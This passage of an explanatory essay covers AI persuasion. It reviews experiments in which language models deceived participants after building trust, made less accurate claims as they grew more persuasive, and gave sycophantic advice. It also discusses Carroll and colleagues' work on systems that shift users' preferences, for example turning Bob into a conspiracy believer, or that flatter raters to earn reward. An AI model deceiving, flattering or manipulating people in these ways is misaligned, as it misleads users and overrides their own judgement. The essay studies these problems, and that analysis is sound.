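The student numbers in the first two rows include another group whose adviser was right half the time, but the table leaves out that group's results. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not significantly change the model's influence. With feedback, people became more sceptical, but not as sceptical as they could have been. When there are only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because the person can choose the opposite.

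When participants got feedback, the model could also use its record of good advice to deceive them. In the third row, the model had been right four times, then persuaded two thirds of participants to abandon a correct answer they had held with about 95 percent confidence. Lin's slides describe this method for exploiting a learner. The guarantees for people who learn from experience also assume feedback every round, which someone who skips the statistics course does not get.

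In a later experiment with 263 decision-makers, GPT-5 was more persuasive than human advisers from the first question. People seemed to start with high trust and lose it when they saw mistakes. They were poor at judging why those mistakes happened. Participants who had seen GPT-4.5 fail four times thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely.

### Many facts, and less accurate ones

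The largest experiments on the role of information are political. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. The model tried to move them towards a set position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. The study measured their agreement with written statements on a 100-point scale.

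The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to supply facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Giving the language model information about the person added only about 0.4 points. A sender in the Bayesian persuasion model would usually gain more from this information, because it has to know what belief will change the person's choice.

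Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of selecting true facts. It also varied the instructions rather than the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may have persuaded people. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across strategies was 0.76, but the interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), gives more support to the explanation that making more claims persuades people. The number of checkable claims accounted for much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders and also predicted which humans were more persuasive.

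The number of facts has no special role in the persuasion model. If the number sways people, they are probably treating selected facts as a fair sample, like the readers who took students' accounts at face value.

### Selective advice that still improved decisions

An assistant with nothing to sell may still favour whatever the user already thinks. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured both this tendency and its effects. 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing, sharing money and estimating a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a conversation of about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

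The models were selective, with 62 percent of the considerations they raised supporting the user's leaning. Yet the conversations moved people away from their leanings. Without advice, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and advice reduced this gap by 0.22. In tasks with a correct answer, it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent had expected sycophantic advice to widen the gap.

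Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the opposing considerations counted for more because people had often overlooked them. Someone leaning towards the statistics course has probably thought of most of its attractions already. If the assistant lists five reasons to enrol and three not to, only the three may be new to that person. This also explains why the result differs from Chandra and colleagues' simulations, in which the sycophantic bot chose the response that would most strengthen the user's opinion.

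More selection did reduce the benefit. When the models were told to help users feel confident in their leaning, the supporting share rose to 77 percent and the gap was about the same as with no advice. Of these experiments, this comes closest to testing selection alone, but the instruction also made the models more agreeable and flattering. Of selection, agreeableness and flattery, selection, measured as the share of supporting considerations, best predicted the effect on choices, and flattery predicted it least. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, also found little role for tone. Their 616 participants in the United Kingdom discussed feminism, most of them aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. Nearly every conversation was sycophantic, but sycophancy was not associated with changes of opinion.

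The findings on selective advice are compatible with those on the funds. The fund chatbot had a fixed target and argued for it against anyone who disagreed. The models in Conlon and Schwardmann had no target of their own, and more than a third of the considerations they gave supported the other side.

### Changed beliefs and changed tastes

A smaller gap between people's choices is not always an improvement. Two people who disagree about what coffee is worth to them may both be right, unlike two people who disagree about the amount of a tax bill. Advice that brings the coffee drinkers together could be correcting their mistakes or reducing a real difference in taste. Participants were more certain of their choices after the conversations, even in tasks with no correct answer, but this doesn't show which of these happened. Advice seemed to push people further apart in only one decision, how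 much they would pay for two bags of coffee, and with 30 decisions, one such result could easily be chance.

The fund experiment avoids this problem by making taste irrelevant, so it provides no evidence about taste. Political opinions depend on both taste and factual beliefs. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far, or not far enough, opinions moved towards the position it took. They also moved in the feminist direction when it was assigned no position. People may have learned facts about pay and violence, or come to care more or less about equality.

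Most of these studies also measure one choice or opinion right after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants a month later and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Part of the effect was therefore more than a passing reaction to the chat, but a change in either beliefs or tastes could last that long.

Moore and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of facts from changes in what people cared about, in a version of their game where 79 people played with their own values. The persuaders' success rose to 66 percent for o3 and 45 percent for people. Based on the values that targets had reported in an earlier survey, the facts alone should have been enough to win only 12 and 4 percent of the games, respectively. Moore and colleagues infer that the persuaders probably changed how much the targets cared about each effect. But the survey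 recorded only whether a target liked, disliked or was indifferent to something. Someone who cared a lot about safety and slightly about speed would appear to care equally about both, and could then choose a fast proposal or a safe one for reasons unrelated to the persuader.

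## Messages that change what the person wants

Every result so far assumes that a message can change what the person believes but not what they would want if they knew the facts. In these models, even someone with present bias has the same tastes whatever the assistant tells them. In a 2019 review, Kamenica separated influence through information from influence through preferences, and the theory of persuasion covers only the first. An assistant that someone talks to every evening probably influences them in both ways.

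A message changes preferences if it alters how the person ranks their actions in a state they already know. Someone who is certain that the statistics course would not suit them would rather skip it. More evidence about the fit can't reverse this ranking because they are already certain, so a message that does reverse it has changed what they want.

Suppose the assistant offers a sample statistics lesson. The person enjoys working through the data, as they would have in any decent lesson, and so discovers a taste they already had. In a second version, the person has no such taste beforehand, but the assistant builds the lesson around their favourite football team and congratulates them at every step. They come away with a liking for statistics that a different lesson would not have given them. In a third version, the assistant offers no lesson and says that serious people study statistics,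 so enrolling begins to feel like proof of being serious. The person knows no more about the lectures than before, but skipping them has become less attractive. In all three versions, the person ends up saying they would like to enrol, but only the first version fits the model.

### Learning a taste or acquiring one

One can object that the person learned something in every version. Perhaps they would always have liked statistics after a lesson about football, and have now found this out. In economics, this objection goes back at least to Stigler and Becker, who argued in 1977 that economists should explain changes in behaviour by prices and circumstances, never by changes in taste. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) interprets the assumption of fixed tastes as the claim that a person's learning has already settled, which is reasonable if their surroundings stay the same for long enough.

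The model excludes tastes that depend on the assistant's own messages, so it does not cover the change even when redescribed in this way. It may be a fact about the person that they would enjoy statistics after an hour of praise, but the course is worth more to them only if they hear that praise.

Bayes plausibility also provides a test of whether messages do more than inform people. Suppose the course is worth £100 to a person it suits and nothing to anyone else. Someone who sees a 0.3 probability that it suits them would then pay up to £30. If messages only inform people, the most they would pay must still average £30. The table compares the persuasive policy with the same policy plus praise that makes enrolling worth £15 more to everyone.

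| Average willingness to pay | Course suits | Course does not suit | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | £30 | £30 | £30 |
| Persuasive policy | £50 | £21 | £30 |
| Persuasive policy with praise | £65 | £36 | £45 |

Information moves the average amounts that the two groups would pay further apart. Praise raises both amounts, whatever the state, and information alone cannot explain the rise in the overall average from £30 to £45. Enrolments would be a poor measure here, because the persuasive policy raises them from 0 to 60 in 100 without changing the average amount that people would pay. The average must also include everyone who received a message, not just those who remained interested.

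*Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) applies the same logic to repeated choice. It compares people who are learning a fixed taste with people whose taste changes over time. A single round of choices cannot distinguish the two groups, but a sequence can. People who are learning cannot expect to value something more tomorrow than they do today, or they would already value it more. So if they are choosing between two brands, some of those who bought the less popular one last time must buy it again. If all of them were certain to switch, they would have expected this and switched already. Tastes in this model change on their own, not in response to messages, so the paper supports the reasoning behind the test but does not show how well the test would work on an assistant.

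*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) adds a way to tell when people have finished learning their own taste, based on how they rank sets of options they will choose from later. Once someone is certain of their taste, any further change in how they rank actions in a known state cannot come from learning.

Some changes in taste would pass the plausibility test. Suppose nobody likes statistics before the sample lesson, and the lesson makes a random 30 in 100 people like it and puts the rest off. If people expected this, they would pay £30 on average both before and after the lesson, just as they would if it had revealed tastes they already had. A second lesson by a different teacher might distinguish the two cases, because existing tastes should show up in both lessons, while the second lesson may create a taste in different people.

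The average can also rise when tastes have not changed. People may have started with the wrong prior. If the course would in fact suit half of them, the students' accounts (favourable with probability 0.8 or 0.2) raise the average from £30 to £36, and full disclosure raises it to £50. People may also update naively, taking an account at face value when the assistant has picked the best of three. They would then pay £44 on average, almost the same as after the praise. Finally, a message may mention something they had never thought of, such as a statistics course about football results. Bayes' rule doesn't cover possibilities to which a person had assigned no probability.

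More data can help with some of these confounds. If half of the people who take the course without talking to the assistant enjoy it, the prior of 0.3 was too low. Naive readers should lower their valuations once they find out whether the course suits them, but people who have come to value the status may not. Moore and colleagues ran a rough version of the test when they compared how often persuaders won with how often the facts alone should have won. Any of these confounds could have contributed to the gap between the two rates.

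### Interpretations and wishful beliefs

An assistant can also raise average beliefs by explaining evidence instead of choosing it. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who take the data as given and supply an interpretation. The receiver accepts an interpretation if it makes the data at least as probable as their own does. In the main example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who thinks the chance of success is the same every time, but has no idea what it is, gives the sixth startup a 57 percent chance. A persuader says that the entrepreneur has changed and only the last three startups count, which implies an 80 percent chance. This story makes the whole record five times as probable (8.3 percent against 1.7), so the investor accepts it even though it is false. An assistant could tell the same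 story to somebody who abandoned two evening courses and then finished three.

The story has to fit the data, which limits how far it can move a belief. The receiver's new belief in a state cannot exceed the prior for that state divided by the probability of the data under their own interpretation. In the example of the students' accounts, a favourable account has an overall probability of 0.38, so a story can raise the person's belief from 0.63 to at most 0.3 / 0.38, or 0.79. An unfavourable account has a probability of 0.62, and the best story about it can raise their belief only to 0.48, just below what they need to enrol. An assistant that always told the best story would produce an average belief of 0.6, twice the prior, without changing anyone's tastes.

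Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers don't ask why the persuader prefers this story or how many others it could have told. Such receivers can end up worse off on average than with no persuasion, which cannot happen to a correct reasoner who knows the disclosure policy. A second assistant would not help much, because persuaders who compete by offering interpretations tend to cancel out the effect of the evidence, although competition over which evidence to show can lead to full disclosure. For example, the second assistant could say that favourable accounts turn up whether or not a course suits people. That story fits the data perfectly and would return the person's belief to 0.3.

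People may also distort their own beliefs. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, model a receiver who enjoys looking forward to good outcomes. The receiver shifts their belief towards the outcomes they hope for, but incurs a psychological penalty that grows as the belief moves away from the correct posterior. A parameter ρ measures how wishful the receiver is.

Suppose skipping the course is worth 0, and enrolling is worth 1 if the course suits the person and −1 if it does not. A correct reasoner enrols when the chance that it suits them is at least 0.5. A wishful thinker enrols when the evidence supports a chance of only 1/(1 + e^ρ). With ρ = 0.5, this threshold is 0.38, and a wishful thinker at the threshold believes the chance is 0.62. An assistant that wants enrolment can therefore sign up 79 in 100 wishful thinkers, compared with 60 in 100 correct reasoners. With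 the payoffs used earlier, where correctly skipping is worth as much as correctly enrolling, the wishful thinker's threshold would stay at 0.5.

Wishful thinking can also work against the sender. In one of Augias and Barreto's applications, a health agency wants people to take a preventive treatment. The best outcome is to skip the treatment and face a low risk, so wishful people hope for that. With the illustration's parameter values, a correct reasoner accepts the treatment once the probability of a high risk reaches 0.27, while a wishful one accepts it only once the probability reaches 0.69.

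Augias and Barreto show that a wishful thinker with payoff u chooses exactly as a correct reasoner with payoff e^(ρu) would. Someone who sees only the choices therefore can't tell a wishful belief from a greater taste for risk. Asking about beliefs may help, because in this model people distort only the beliefs that affect the payoff of what they plan to do. *Persuasion with Motivated Beliefs* (Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2018) also starts from people who get utility from their beliefs and sometimes avoid information to protect them.

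Liu (2026), in *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion*, comes closer to preference change. Its receiver judges uncertain losses with some degree of caution and revises that caution after learning the state. The sender influences the revision by choosing what the receiver finds out beforehand. The revision has to be consistent with the receiver's original assessment, which can have the odd result that the receiver becomes less cautious after bad news and more cautious after good news. Suppose a person judges a course by the average of the worst half of its possible outcomes. The course will take 0 or 2 extra hours a week if it is easy and 4 or 10 if it is hard. All four outcomes are equally likely, so the person puts the burden at 7 hours, the average of 4 and 10. If they then learn that the course is hard, they judge it by its plain average, which is still 7. If they learn that it is easy,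 they judge it by its worst case, which is 2.

In Liu's main application, a reinsurer chooses what information to give the insurer that buys cover from it. The framework suits a firm with formal rules for assessing risk better than a person who has just been told that serious people study statistics. In the framework, preferences change only through what the receiver learns, by a rule that both sides know in advance, so praise that carries no information has no effect.

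### Which self should judge

A person's gain from evidence is the difference between two expected payoffs, which must be calculated with the same utility function. Suppose the person at first attaches no status to enrolling. After the assistant's praise, status adds 1.5 to the payoff from enrolling, enough that they would enrol even if they knew the course would not suit them. Someone who had finished the course and seen how much their friends cared might value the status at 0.6. The table gives average payoffs, where the right choice is again worth 1 before status is added.

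| Who enrols, in 100 | Before the praise | After the praise | Fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The 30 it suits | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.18 |
| Everybody | 0.30 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

The earlier self ranks everybody enrolling as the worst outcome, the later self ranks it as the best, and the informed self ranks it in the middle. By the earlier self's standard, an assistant that praises the course leaves people at 0.30, compared with 0.70 if it said nothing. People can't protect themselves by ignoring the praise, because by the time they decide, they no longer want to ignore it. Present bias also makes people disagree with their later selves, but here the assistant's praise causes the disagreement.

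According to *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), the right standard depends on why the preferences changed. The original utility function seems appropriate if the person gave in to temptation, and the new one if they fell ill or became a parent. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. It also gives more authority to decisions made after considering all the information available. A liking for statistics would probably count as legitimate if it grew over eight weeks of work, but not if it came from an evening of flattery. The football lesson is harder to classify, because good teachers also adapt lessons to their students' interests and praise their progress.

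People who expect their preferences to change may prefer not to know certain things. In *Strategic Attribute Learning*, someone studies an option's attributes before deciding on it, and there is a probability p that one attribute will matter c times as much to them by the time they decide. If they foresee this, they avoid learning about that attribute when √p × (c − 1) is at least 1, because their later self would overreact to whatever they learned. The average loss from overreacting is proportional to p(c − 1)², and on the same scale the loss from ignorance is 1. When p is one in four, c has to be at least 3. So someone who thinks there is a one in four chance that the assistant will triple the weight they put on status would do best not to find out how prestigious a course is.

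### When the assistant can change the judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions, to people whose preferences change. In the standard model, each action moves the world from one state to another, and a single fixed reward function scores each step. In the paper's *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, an action can also change the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can score any step, including steps the person took in a different cognitive state. Defining what it means for an AI system to serve this person therefore requires specifying which cognitive state's reward function scores each step.

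In the main example, a system chooses at each step between showing a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, and doing nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob gives a step with conspiracy theories a score of −100 and a step without them a score of 10. As a believer, he gives a step with them 100 and a step without them −100. The table shows the total scores over three steps if Bob starts as his ordinary self.

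| Who scores the steps | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

If Bob scores each step as he experiences it, the system takes one bad step to make Bob easier to satisfy afterwards. Over two steps this totals 0, against 20 for doing nothing, but each further step adds 100 instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible selves and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the new self would be clearly more satisfied on average, a system that scores steps this way and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

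If ordinary Bob gave conspiracy theories a much lower score to reflect how much he minds them, Bob the believer could raise his own scores in response, and the adjustments would never end. Adding up scores from different selves also assumes that the scores share a common scale, and philosophers and economists dispute whether they do.

Another reply is to treat Bob's cognitive state as part of the state of the world and use one reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues answer that we would still have to choose which of Bob's selves should score a step that changes him. Using his cognitive state at the time is the same rule that led the system to turn him into a believer.

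They also apply the same numbers to a second example, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a woman called Diana to exercise. She does not want the nudges when she is tired, but is glad of them once she has energy. Her scores are identical to Bob's, but many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories. A rule based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike. The same problem arises with an assistant that makes people like statistics, since a gifted teacher and a salesman might produce the same scores.

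### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose scores count. In the table, a "reachable" self is one that the system could bring about under some policy.

| Notion | Whose scores count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards influence |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards influence |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no planning ahead | Allows influence that pays at once |
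| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or push people away from them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those of the selves they would have become without the system | Can still reward influence, and gives up on improving those selves |
| Privileged reward | Those of one self that the designer picks | Needs a moral judgement, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with all influence forbidden | Often allows only inaction |
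| ParetoUD | Those of every reachable self | Often allows only inaction |

Some widely used training methods resemble the first three. Recommender systems that learn from clicks score each step by the user's reaction at the time. Chat models often learn from people who rate an answer after reading it. This is close to final reward, and a model can earn a high rating by flattering or misleading the rater. Planning only one step ahead prevents slow manipulation but not clickbait, which gets a good reaction immediately but leaves people disillusioned later.

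Serving one fixed self's preferences can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences urges him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, however unhappy he is. The fully informed self in the course example is a case of privileged reward, and somebody has to decide what that self would want.

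ParetoUD is named after Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". It accepts a policy only if every reachable self finds it at least as good as inaction, and no other policy that meets this condition is better for one self without being worse for another. This extends the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a nudge is legitimate if people agree, both before and after it, that it is beneficial. Only inaction passes for both Bob and Diana. That seems right for Bob, but it means the trainer never gets Diana off the sofa.

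ParetoUD is less restrictive when the assistant has something to tell the person. In the course example, all three selves would rather have the 30 people it suits enrol than have nobody enrol, so full disclosure passes. Having everybody enrol fails, because the earlier self would prefer silence. But the persuasive policy, under which 60 enrol, also passes. It leaves the earlier self at exactly 0.70 and gives the later self 1.60, more than full disclosure would. The test therefore stops the assistant from talking everyone into the course, but still lets it steer people as far as ordinary persuasion would.

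Carroll and colleagues conclude that each notion either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They base this on a handful of small examples, which don't prove that every possible notion fails. They also point out that people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved the problem.

Some of the notions look more cautious than they need to be because of how the framework treats beliefs. Carroll and colleagues think that a change in belief alone should generally not count as a change in someone's reward function. But methods that learn rewards from people's reactions cannot easily separate beliefs from rewards, so the framework allows a cognitive state to include both. A ban on all influence would then stop the assistant from telling a person that a course suits them if hearing this would change their mind. The ban would have the same effect as the penalty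 for changing beliefs, which led an assistant to stay silent.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, address this problem by modeling beliefs and preferences separately. They also separate what the AI does from how its designers have it present options and ask questions, and they divide preferences into several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values. They too expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They think influence is unavoidable, so they aim to constrain it. Their system tries to improve the person's wellbeing within limits on, for example, how far it may set short-term wants against long-term values and how much the person may regret the result.

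Their proposal is a sketch, and its limit on regret relies on the preferences the person has at the end. Bob the believer has no regrets by then, so separate limits on manipulation would have to protect him. Those limits require the system to distinguish changes it has made to someone's beliefs from changes it has made to their preferences, and it can observe neither directly. If praise raised people's average willingness to pay for the course from £30 to £45, the system could wrongly record the rise as permitted learning.
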